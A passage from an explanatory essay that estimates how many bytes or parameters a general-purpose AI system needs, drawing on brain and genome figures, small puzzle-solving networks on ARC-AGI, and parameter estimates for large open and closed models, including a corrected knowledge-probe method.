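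The evidence from brain damage suggests the opposite, for language as well as perception. The regions for producing and understanding speech are in much the same places in different people, which suggests that inherited instructions give them at least somewhat different wiring. Several megabytes could hold instructions for many specialised regions, so this evidence is compatible with the larger genome estimates but harder to reconcile with 6 kilobytes.

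A short learning program could also be very hard to find. Smith estimates that between 10^42 and 10^44 organisms have lived on Earth, not counting viruses, and evolution needed all of those trials to produce the human genome. The genome is therefore some evidence that a short learning program exists, but it doesn't help much to predict how soon anyone will write one.

### Neurons and synapses

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that send and receive its signals. When a signal crosses a synapse, it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) explains that neuroscientists often summarize this effect as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes as the brain learns. A parameter in an artificial network similarly sets how strongly one unit affects the next, so estimates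 commonly count one parameter per synapse.

Estimates of the number of synapses in the brain run from 10^14 to 10^15. The higher figure assumes that every neuron has as many synapses as a large neuron in the cortex, which has many thousands, but most neurons are of other types with fewer. The lower end therefore has better support, and Smith uses a published estimate of 2 × 10^14. At one byte per synapse, the whole range is 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed more, 10,000 terabytes, to store all the synaptic weights in his simulation of a brain. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the connections at every step, which took more computing time but avoided storing them.

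Counting one parameter per synapse could give an estimate that is too high or too low. The brain probably stores a lot of information many times over. Its main visual area contains hundreds of thousands of small patches, each covering its own part of the visual field, and each patch probably has to learn separately how to detect an edge. An artificial network for images can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Synapses also do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. On the other hand, neurons change in other ways, such as how strongly they respond to a given input, and a count of synapses misses any learning stored in those changes.

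### How much the brain computes

Another way to describe the brain in AI terms is to estimate how much computation it does. Carlsmith investigated this for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He spoke to more than thirty experts and compared four methods of estimating how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which asks how many operations it would take to model the brain's machinery in enough detail to reproduce what it can do:

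10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 operations per signal = 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts it less, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. The limit method relies on the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information, which means the brain's power supply limits how many bits it can erase per second. The fourth method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, uses the amount of communication between parts of the brain as a clue to its computing capacity.

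Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at below 10%. He warns against reading too much into these numbers. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when he wrote his report nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. He adds that the experts he talked to may have been more sympathetic than average to low estimates.

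Some people have since argued that 10^14 operations per second is already a conservative upper bound. They multiply the lower synapse count by a rate of about one signal every ten seconds and one operation per signal, which gives 10^13, a tenth of that bound. Even one operation per signal may be more than is needed, because according to one theory, neurons combine their inputs using little more than the logical operations "and" and "or".

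They also argue that a computer need not imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing its behaviour exactly took a PC running at about 3,000 megahertz, but in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs with software that imitated the console approximately. If the same holds for the brain, a program that used its methods without simulating its biology could need perhaps a hundredth of the computation. A ceiling of 10^14 would be close to what a good gaming graphics card can do, which is about 8 × 10^13.

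Critics have raised two objections to this ceiling. The first is that it covers thinking but not learning. The chemical changes by which a synapse learns may involve around ten interacting quantities that change a hundred times a second, and modelling them would take about a thousand operations per synapse per second, or 10^17 in total. The second is that graphics cards are poorly suited to imitating the brain. A card reaches its top speed only on dense blocks of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse, so most of the card's operations would be multiplications by zero. The card would also have to keep fetching the synaptic weights from memory, and one critic calculates that this alone would occupy a hundred such cards.

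The hardware objection applies only if the program copies the brain's network connection by connection, and the proponents say it need not. However, their case depends on a program that nobody has written, and the analogy with games consoles doesn't show how large the saving would be for a brain. The objection about learning is harder to dismiss, because a system that could not learn on the job would be unable to do part of what a capable person does.

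### From computation to parameters

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* converts Carlsmith's range into a parameter count by assuming that a model performs about ten operations per parameter each time it processes an input. A model that did one second's worth of the brain's computation per input would then need 10^12 to 10^16 parameters.

The next step allows for the way developers train models. They could train a smaller model for a very long time, until it stopped improving, but they usually get better value from a somewhat larger model and less training. The extra size needed to reach the same accuracy is:

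size ratio = (1 + a)^(1/a)

Here *a* compares how fast errors fall as the model grows with how fast they fall as the training data grow. For *a* between 0.5 and 1, the ratio is between 2.25 and 2, so the final range is about 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^16 parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, that is 2 to 20,000 terabytes.

This range should be *sufficient* for any task a person can do in a second or less. It assumes that the entire brain is devoted to that one task, which certainly overestimates the size needed. Much smaller networks can already sort photographs into categories or choose a competent move in Go. The idea is that a system could then do longer work in one-second steps, feeding the result of each into the next, although nobody has shown that all human thought divides up this way.

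The figure of ten operations per parameter is the weak point in the storage estimate. Current networks usually perform two operations per active parameter, which would make the range five times higher. A model with mostly idle parameters, such as Mistral Large 4, would need still more storage.

### How much people remember

Instead of counting synapses, one can test how much a person has actually learned. The psychologist Thomas Landauer did this in the 1980s, and Smith describes his method. People tried to guess words missing from a passage of prose. They got 48% right if they had never seen the passage and 63% if they had read it before. Landauer took the improvement as a measure of what they had remembered:

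log₂(63 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.4 bits per word

At the speed people read, this came to 1.2 bits per second, and a similar test with pictures gave 2.3. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, a rate of about 2 bits per second adds up to a few billion bits. After allowing for forgetting, Landauer estimated about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

Smith thinks Landauer's estimate is about ten times too low. It assumes that an average word carries about 1 bit of information, but experiments in which people bet on how a text will continue suggest a much higher figure. Smith's corrected estimate is 10^10 bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, though he reaches it by crude scaling and says the experiments should be repeated properly. The figure may also be low because the experiment doesn't measure what people already knew about language and the world, which is reflected in the 48% they could guess in advance, or skills such as recognising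 a voice or catching a ball.

Reports of exceptional memory have led to higher estimates. "Elizabeth", a teacher, could reportedly look at a pattern of a million random dots with one eye and, hours later, combine it in her mind with a second pattern to reveal a hidden shape. If she could have stored such images all day long for 50 years, which is a large assumption, her memory would have held about 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes. Smith also notes that the hidden shapes were simple ones such as a T, which she might have made out after memorising only 1% of the dots. Feats of deliberate memorising involve far less information. Rajan Mahadevan recited 31,811 digits of pi from memory, which would fit into about 13 kilobytes.

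A more recent argument uses language models to estimate how much information the brain stores. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge that language models also have, such as grammar, vocabulary and general facts, and one person's share of that knowledge might be compressed into about 10^10 bits. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives about 10 gigabytes, or 100 on more cautious assumptions. Critics have answered that this assumes the point in dispute, that a language model already contains everything human-level language requires. The argument's key number also comes from large AI systems, so it is not independent evidence when comparing the brain with those systems.

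Alan Turing made the best-known early guess in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind opponent. In this game, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing reported that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favored the lower ones because he thought only a small part of that capacity was used for the higher kinds of thinking. His figure matches Landauer's, but he did not base it on measurements, and a machine that converses well may still be unable to do much of a capable person's work.

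### Why the brain only shows what is enough

Bottom-up estimates often start from the brain because it is the only system that everybody agrees is general. It has all the required abilities, so its correction factor for missing abilities is one. Like a large commercial model, it still needs a correction for removable size, but nobody has been able to measure that by removing everything from a brain that thinking doesn't require.

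The brain probably has more capacity than a general-purpose AI system would need. Part of it deals with smell, balance and the control of muscles. Neurons are also slow and unreliable, so the brain needs spare capacity and has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do in sequence. Evolution favoured brains without wasted neurons, because each neuron uses energy and makes the head heavier, but there was no similar pressure to reduce the number of bytes. A brain can therefore use little energy and still need thousands of synapses for something that a program could store in a few bits.

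Carlsmith makes the same point about computation. None of his four methods gives the minimum needed, since the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way. The brain proves that 86 billion living neurons are sufficient, but the claim that 1,000 terabytes are sufficient also assumes that one byte per synapse captures everything that matters.

The published answers run from kilobytes to thousands of terabytes mainly because the authors measure different things about the same person:

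| What the estimate measures | Size | Counterpart in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees | 6 KB to 1 MB | a change to learning code that nobody has |
| Inherited instructions relevant to the brain | 300 KB to 15 MB | the learning code |
| Whole genome | 715 MB | the learning code, with a wide margin |
| What a person remembers | 125 MB to 1.25 TB | learned information, stored compactly |
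| All synapses | 100 to 10,000 TB | learned parameters, stored the way the brain stores them |

A finished system has to store what it has learned, and only the last two rows measure this. By Smith's figures of 10^10 bits of memory and 2 × 10^14 synapses, the brain has 20,000 synapses for every bit that tests can detect. Either the brain uses its space very inefficiently by a computer's standards, or the tests miss most of what people know. A finished system might need only a few gigabytes in the first case, but hundreds of terabytes in the second. Neuroscientists do not yet know how much each explanation contributes. The question is easier to study in artificial networks, because their developers know exactly how many bytes each network takes up and can test what it has learned.

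## Estimates built up from small trained models

A bottom-up estimate from artificial networks begins with a list of the abilities a general-purpose system needs, such as the ten in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The estimator then finds the smallest network known to have each ability and combines the sizes into one figure. How to combine them depends on how much of a network different abilities can share.

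### Combining the sizes

Suppose that solving visual puzzles takes 7 million parameters, solving competition mathematics takes 1.5 billion, and conversing sensibly on most subjects takes 4 billion. (Only the first number comes from a real network.) If the three abilities can share nearly all their machinery, a network big enough for the most demanding one has room for the others, and the total is close to the largest size. If they share nothing, the system amounts to three networks side by side, and the total is the sum:

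- maximum rule: 4 billion parameters
- sum rule: 0.007 + 1.5 + 4 ≈ 5.5 billion parameters

At 8 bits per parameter, the maximum is 4 gigabytes and the sum is 5.5 gigabytes, so the choice of rule hardly matters here. It would matter if ten abilities each needed 4 billion parameters, because the maximum would be 4 billion and the sum 40 billion. This tenfold difference is the largest possible with ten abilities, since no ability can need more parameters than the maximum.

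The true minimum can lie outside the range between the two results. It is lower if someone could build smaller networks for the hardest abilities, since each size on the list is the smallest that anyone has got to work so far. It is higher if the abilities need extra machinery to work together. For example, an engineer designing a bridge applies mathematics, language and spatial reasoning to the same problem, so three separate networks could not do her job without passing work to one another.

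Under either rule, the largest entries determine the result. The puzzle-solving network contributes about 0.1% of the sum, so a tenfold error in its size would barely change the total. Omitting one demanding ability could affect the result more than everything else.

An experiment by Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, bears on which rule is more accurate. They trained a separate network of 13.6 million parameters on each of four kinds of puzzle. The networks solved 98% of hard Sudokus, 85% of mazes, 96% of arithmetic puzzles with missing signs, and 66% of problems in the Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. By the maximum rule, one network of 13.6 million parameters should be able to handle all four kinds, and by the sum rule it would take about 54 million. A single network of 27.3 million parameters,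 trained on all four together, solved 28% of the arithmetic puzzles, fewer than 0.1% of the Game of Life problems, and no Sudokus or mazes.

That result is only weak evidence for the sum rule, because it comes from one training run that ended after 300 of the planned 2,000 passes through the data. The network may have failed because it was poorly trained rather than too small. Sharing seems to work better between puzzles of the same kind. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, found that a network reached the same score with less computation when it trained on many visual puzzles together than when it trained on each separately. He suspects that much of what the puzzles share is elementary, such as the handling of colours and grid sizes. Large language models are better evidence for the maximum rule, since one network can translate, program and explain chemistry.

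### The Tiny Recursive Model

The 7-million-parameter network in the example is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau built to solve puzzles and described in *Less is More* (2025). Its best-known results are on ARC-AGI, a series of tests started by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

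The puzzles require no language or specialised knowledge, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). They assume only ideas that children usually have by age four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 is harder, but at least two ordinary people solved each of its puzzles.

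The Tiny Recursive Model has only two layers, which it applies repeatedly. Besides the puzzle it is solving, it keeps two sets of numbers, one for its current answer and one for intermediate results. In each cycle, it updates the intermediate results six times, then uses them to update the answer once. It runs three cycles per round, for 16 rounds. During training, the answer is compared with the correct one after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has so far.

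Before training, a program makes 1,000 variants of every ARC puzzle by swapping colours and by rotating, mirroring or shifting the grids. The network later attempts all the variants of a test puzzle and submits its two most common answers, the maximum the rules allow. With this procedure it solved 44.6% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% in ARC-AGI-2.

Jolicoeur-Martineau lists scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 of 15.8% and 1.3% for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and 37.0% and 4.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI's Grok 4 was already ahead of the small network, with 66.7% and 16.0%. Large models then improved quickly, and the small network's lead over most of them was brief. Chollet and colleagues report 31% on ARC-AGI-2 for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released late in 2025. Still, the small network's 7 million parameters take up only 14 megabytes at 16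 bits each.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes an even smaller system, CompressARC, a network of 76,000 parameters that solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without advance training. For each puzzle, it starts from random parameters and trains only on that puzzle, looking for the shortest description of it. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card. Because the system has no trained parameters to store, its stored size is just that of its code and the libraries the code calls.

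### Models with billions of parameters

Language models with a few billion parameters vary widely in their scores on the same puzzles. McGovern recounts that entrants in the 2024 ARC competition used models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, trained them on ARC puzzles in advance and then trained them again on the test puzzles' worked examples. These entries scored above 40% on ARC-AGI-1 but only a few per cent on ARC-AGI-2. By contrast, in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) report a score of about 2% for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They trained it briefly on the original examples and did not let it reason in writing, so its low score reflects a deliberately simple method more than its size.

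The winning entry in the 2025 competition did better, solving 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Entries had to run on four Nvidia L4 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, so that score required at most about 96 gigabytes of graphics memory.

A model with about 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it is small enough for one good desktop computer. Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested two models of this size from Alibaba's Qwen family without extra training. The table lists them alongside the puzzle networks, including the redesigned Tiny Recursive Model from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026). All the scores allow two attempts, except possibly CompressARC's.

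| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Redesign by Glass and colleagues | 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Network by Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 13.6 million | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 36.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 31.5% | 0.8% |

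The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from a public set of only 120 puzzles, so 0.8% is a single puzzle, and the difference between 7.8% and 8.3% is less than one.

The comparison also favours the small networks because they trained on this one kind of puzzle, including the worked examples from the test puzzles. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained an ordinary small network the same way, without applying its layers repeatedly, and it scored 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1. This training alone was therefore enough for a tiny network to match the two Qwen models. Those models also scored zero or nearly zero on the Sudokus, the mazes and even the arithmetic puzzles, which have at most seven missing signs. These scores are surprisingly low for models of their size, so the format of the test may have put them at a disadvantage.

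A 27-billion-parameter language model is still the better starting point for estimating general ability, because it already has language and a broad stock of facts. It takes up 27 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest that language models could call compact puzzle solvers as tools. Adding their 13.6-million-parameter network would enlarge the 27-billion-parameter model by 0.05%. If every missing ability took so few parameters to add, the correction for missing abilities would be very close to one. But solving puzzles that need no knowledge is probably among the abilities that take the fewest parameters.

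### Running time, search and stored documents in place of parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model is small because it reuses the same parameters many times. Three cycles of seven updates, repeated over 16 rounds, add up to 336 passes through the network for each variant of a puzzle, or 336,000 for all 1,000 variants. On the largest grids, which have 900 cells, this comes to:

336,000 passes × 900 cells × 7,000,000 parameters × 2 operations ≈ 4 × 10^15 operations

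Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, could write about 40,000 tokens with that many operations. The two systems therefore differ much less in computation than in file size.

Some of this computation is worth more than the rest. Roye-Azar and colleagues examined a public copy of the Tiny Recursive Model and found that it solved 29.25% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it answered each one once, and 40% when it voted over 1,000 variants. Repeating the recursion added little, since accuracy with voting was already 38.25% after the first step and stopped at 40.5%. Sudoku rewards persistence more. Glass and colleagues ran one trained network for different numbers of rounds, and the share of Sudokus it solved rose each time they doubled the number:

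| Rounds | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 16 | 91.2% |
| 32 | 94.8% |
| 64 | 96.7% |

The file was the same size throughout, but an estimator who required 95% accuracy would call this network too small with 16 rounds and large enough with 64.

Game-playing programs make a similar exchange through search. A program such as DeepMind's AlphaZero uses a network to evaluate positions as it searches possible moves. A smaller network is less accurate, but searching a move or two further ahead can make up for some of that. Large language models can also improve with extra computation while the network stays fixed. Chollet and colleagues checked a program by the company Poetiq that makes Gemini 3 Pro test and revise its answers. They found that it raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. They add that the underlying model still needs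 enough knowledge of the subject, which repeated attempts cannot supply.

Stored documents can supply those facts, but they take up space. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter is a 2-gigabyte file. Adding the 74 gigabytes of Wikipedia passages and index that Yang and Seo started from would bring the system to about 76 gigabytes. A better index might take up far less space, and a model that looks things up on the internet uses documents stored elsewhere.

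Working memory also adds to the total. Roye-Azar and colleagues measured a peak of 2.4 gigabytes for the Tiny Recursive Model on a graphics card, more than a hundred times the size of its 7 million parameters at 16 bits. Llama 3, which has over a thousand times as many parameters, needed 6.1 gigabytes in the same test. The small model was still much faster, taking 32 milliseconds per grid compared with more than 4 seconds for Llama 3.

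### Why the results tend to be too low

Much of the Tiny Recursive Model's memory probably holds a second set of learned numbers that the figure of 7 million leaves out. The network has a separate code of 512 numbers for each variant of each puzzle, and it learns these codes during training:

1,000 puzzles × 1,000 variants × 512 numbers = 512 million parameters

For this reason McGovern considers it "more a 500M+ parameter model" than a 7-million-parameter one. The codes are also essential, since the network solved nothing when Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced them with a blank code or with codes from other puzzles.

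Counting the whole table overstates the system's size, because the system can delete the codes for one puzzle before starting the next. The codes for a single puzzle have only 512,000 numbers, which would bring the total to about 7.5 million. But the system has to learn the codes for each new puzzle from the worked examples. When McGovern adjusted only the codes and left the rest of the network unchanged, the score on new puzzles was close to zero. He had to retrain the entire network, for up to twelve hours on four graphics cards, to solve 6.67% of the competition's semi-private puzzles. Learning from the examples is legitimate, since people also learn each puzzle's rule that way, but it means the 14-megabyte file can solve new puzzles only as part of a larger system that includes the training program and the hardware to run it.

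Each version of the model is also limited to one kind of puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and the design that solved 87.4% of the Sudokus failed on every maze. An estimate that adds up the sizes of such networks still leaves out a component that can recognise an unfamiliar problem and choose which network to use.

Researchers also choose designs and training runs partly by their scores on the test. Jolicoeur-Martineau settled on two layers because they scored better than four on the Sudoku test puzzles. When Glass and colleagues retrained the Tiny Recursive Model, it solved 77.3% of the Sudokus at the end of training and 88.3% at its best point, which they identified using a sample of the test puzzles. Someone working on a new kind of problem without an answer key could not find the best point this way. The smallest model that reaches a given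 score on a familiar test may therefore be too small to reach it on new problems of the same difficulty.

Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, as with EfficientQA's 29-megabyte entry, whose questions were written by a larger model. The finished file works without the teacher, so it still shows that a file of its size is enough for the tasks it can do. But the small model probably learned mainly what its developers asked the teacher to demonstrate, and its skills may not extend further. It may need the teacher again to learn a new task, in which case the estimate should include the teacher's size. This objection doesn't apply to CompressARC or the Tiny Recursive Model, which had no teacher.

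The most serious problem is abilities that no small model has shown, because the estimator has no size to enter for them. These include long-term memory storage, on which even GPT-5 scored zero, and work on long projects. A capable person can work towards a goal for months, whereas a puzzle network only returns one grid. Chollet and colleagues designed the next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, to require exploration, planning, memory and goal discovery, which the earlier puzzles hardly test.

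A small model might be able to do every step of a project and still fail at the whole. If a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of its projects. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90%. Short tests barely distinguish the two systems, and nobody knows how much larger a model would need to be to get from the first level of reliability to the second. Checking and correcting the work could provide some of that reliability, but it would take more running time and would work only if the system can recognise its mistakes.

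### Why the results could still be too high

These estimates use the sizes of networks that researchers are still learning how to design. The Tiny Recursive Model beat an earlier network with 27 million parameters, which scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, and its successors have beaten it without being larger. The redesign by Glass and colleagues adds no parameters. The network keeps running averages of its results, some of which change quickly and others slowly, and reads its answer only from the slow ones. Without the averages, it solved 99% of the training Sudokus but only 55% of the test ones. With them, it solved 91% of the test puzzles.

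Glass and colleagues also found a flaw in the original model's training data. Many mazes have several equally short solutions, but the test accepts only the one that a particular program would choose. Rotating or mirroring a maze can change which solution the program chooses, and the training data did not account for this. After they corrected the solutions and adjusted the training method, the original design scored 94.5% at its best point in training, compared with the published 85.3%. Treating the published score as the limit for 7 million parameters would therefore have underestimated what a model of that size can learn, because problems with the training had lowered the score.

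Shakhvalieva and colleagues isolated the effect of training even more cleanly. They kept the network, the data and the computation needed for an answer the same, and changed only how far back through the repetitions the training program sends its corrections. On arithmetic puzzles whose results lay outside the range used in training, final accuracy varied from 8% to 71% across eight settings. Making the network larger did not consistently improve its scores. Jolicoeur-Martineau had likewise found that extra layers made her network worse, because it memorised the training puzzles.

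These results make it likely that current models are larger than these narrow tasks require. They support a smaller total only if the abilities that take up most of the space also need less than they now use. Even among puzzles, the gains have been uneven. Better designs with 7 to 14 million parameters have raised scores by up to 15 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by about four on ARC-AGI-2.

A better procedure can reduce the storage needed for reasoning, but a system must still store facts somewhere. Reasoning and knowledge are hard to separate in today's systems. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI reasoning still depends on a model's knowledge of the subject in a way that human reasoning does not, and they list separating knowledge from reasoning among the new ideas that general intelligence still needs. If this can be done, a small reasoning network with a compact store of facts could replace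 much of a large language model.

### Could 30 million parameters be enough?

People have argued online about whether a network of 30 million parameters could be general-purpose, with command of language and a reasonable knowledge of the world. One sceptic would be only mildly surprised by a human-level system with a trillion parameters and would take seriously the possibility of a weak one with 30 billion, but would be very doubtful about 4 billion. At 30 million, he expects at most a system that is superb in one narrow field, like a brilliant Go program. Thirty million parameters take up 60 megabytes at 16 bits each, which he thinks is too little space for language and general knowledge, even as compressed text. He adds that the brain has about three million times as many synapses as such a network has parameters.

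The comparison with the brain is the weaker of his two arguments, because we know that the brain's size is enough for human reasoning but not whether it is necessary. Others point out that human reasoning evolved quickly, perhaps mostly by enlarging an ape's brain, so evolution has had little time to make it compact. One reply is that a chimpanzee's brain, which has much the same design, is evidently not enough. That suggests size matters for brains of this design, but it doesn't show how large a different design would need to be.

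The argument about storage is more direct and can be roughly checked. Sixty megabytes is 480 million bits. Good compression programs store English text at about 2 bits per character, so 60 megabytes would hold 240 million characters, or about 400 books of 100,000 words. That is enough for a dictionary, a grammar and a shelf of textbooks in every school subject. But 60 megabytes is half of Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers and a twentieth of Smith's. So the sceptic is probably right that it is too little for a system that must store an educated adult's knowledge in its parameters, though the shortfall could be as small as a factor of two.

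Even if a network could look up facts in stored documents, it would still have to understand what it read. The puzzle networks provide no evidence that 30 million parameters are enough for this, because ARC puzzles, Sudokus and mazes contain no language. The nearest test of breadth at this size is Shakhvalieva and colleagues' joint network, which had 27.3 million parameters and failed to learn four kinds of puzzle at once. Longer or better training might have changed that result, but the network would have had to improve a great deal before it was worth adding English.

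## Estimates that start from the largest current systems

A top-down estimate starts from one of the largest current models, which already have the command of English and the general knowledge that a 30-million-parameter network lacks. The estimator has to know how large the model is and whether it already counts as general-purpose. Both are hard to establish, because the companies with the most capable models keep the sizes secret and people disagree about what the models can do.

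### Published sizes

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer cannot hide its size. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest Chinese open-weight models before it, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, have 1.6 trillion each. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion. At 8 bits per parameter, these four models each take up between about 1 and 2.8 terabytes.

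The active parameter counts are far smaller than the totals. Trinity-Large-Thinking, an open model from the American start-up Arcee AI, has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 4 of its 256 experts for each token. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, it has about 13 billion active parameters, or 3% of the total. The share for Mistral Large 4 is about 5%.

A model's abilities can also change while its size stays the same. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral AI trained the model for three more weeks before releasing the weights. Its scores on coding and cyber defence rose, and it still had about a trillion parameters.

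Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rarely disclose parameter counts. This matters less than it used to, because open models are close behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the top ten models on a widely used index on 1 September 2026, of which the first four were closed and the next four open. It also cites a calculation by the research group Epoch AI that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average. On those figures, an open model with one to three trillion parameters can do roughly what the best closed model could do four months earlier, whatever the closed model's size. However, the comparison is based on test scores, and an open model can match a closed one on the tests but still be worse at untested work.

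### Estimating closed models from what they know

Outsiders can estimate the size of a closed model from its speed and price. A model with more active parameters does more computation for each token, so it tends to be slower or more expensive. But outsiders do not know which chips the company uses, how many customers share them, how many bits it stores per parameter, or how much profit it makes. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) puts the resulting uncertainty at more than a factor of two.

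Li's own method uses obscure facts. A model can calculate the product of two numbers it has never seen together, but to state that the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded in 1810, it must have stored the date. If each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information, a model that has stored more such facts should have more parameters.

Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. The easiest tier includes naming the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes naming the country where Tadekho Hill is (Canada). Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing capability. Each question went into the tier of the least capable model that could answer it, and questions that none of the six could answer went into the seventh. Most of the harder questions came from Wikidata, a public database, or were about little-known computer scientists. For full marks on a scientist, a model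 had to name the research field and something specific, such as a paper or a colleague, because the field alone was too easy to guess.

He then tested 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to their average scores:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate a closed model, Li reads the line backwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%:

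(0.826 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159 ≈ 3.67, and 10^3.67 billion ≈ 4.7 trillion parameters

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated size. An error of five points would double or halve the estimate.

Li checked the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models, but some errors were much larger. The method estimated 490 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. The 90% range for any one model extends about a factor of 3.2 in each direction from the central estimate, which gives 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Li's central estimate is 1.6 trillion and the range is 0.5 to 5.1 trillion.

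These ranges understate the uncertainty for the largest models, because Li had hardly any open models with a trillion parameters or more. Beyond 1.6 trillion, where there is no data, the line is an extrapolation. Kimi K3 would be a good test of whether it stays straight.

### Why the estimate for GPT-5.5 changed

The first version of Li's paper, in April 2026, gave much larger figures of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. Two critics, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran his code and found that most of the excess came from a scoring rule.

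In that version, each wrong answer subtracted a point. Small models guess freely, so their scores on the hard tiers should have been negative. According to the paper, negative scores counted, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised the average score of models below a billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, while the average for models above 500 billion rose only from 0.51 to 0.57. The line therefore became flatter, so each extra point of score corresponded to a larger increase in size, and estimated parameter counts rose most for the models with the highest scores.

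Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about scientists used a name that at least two established researchers share. After both corrections, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters. They warn against treating this as the true size, and take the sixfold change as evidence that the method depends too heavily on its setup.

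Li accepted the criticism and revised the paper. The new version has no penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the disputed rule has no effect. He also removed 89 questions of his own choosing.

| Version | Treatment of wrong answers | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | minus one point, but no tier score below zero | 9.7 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | minus one point, negative scores allowed | 1.5 trillion |
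| Li, revised version | no penalty | 4.7 trillion |

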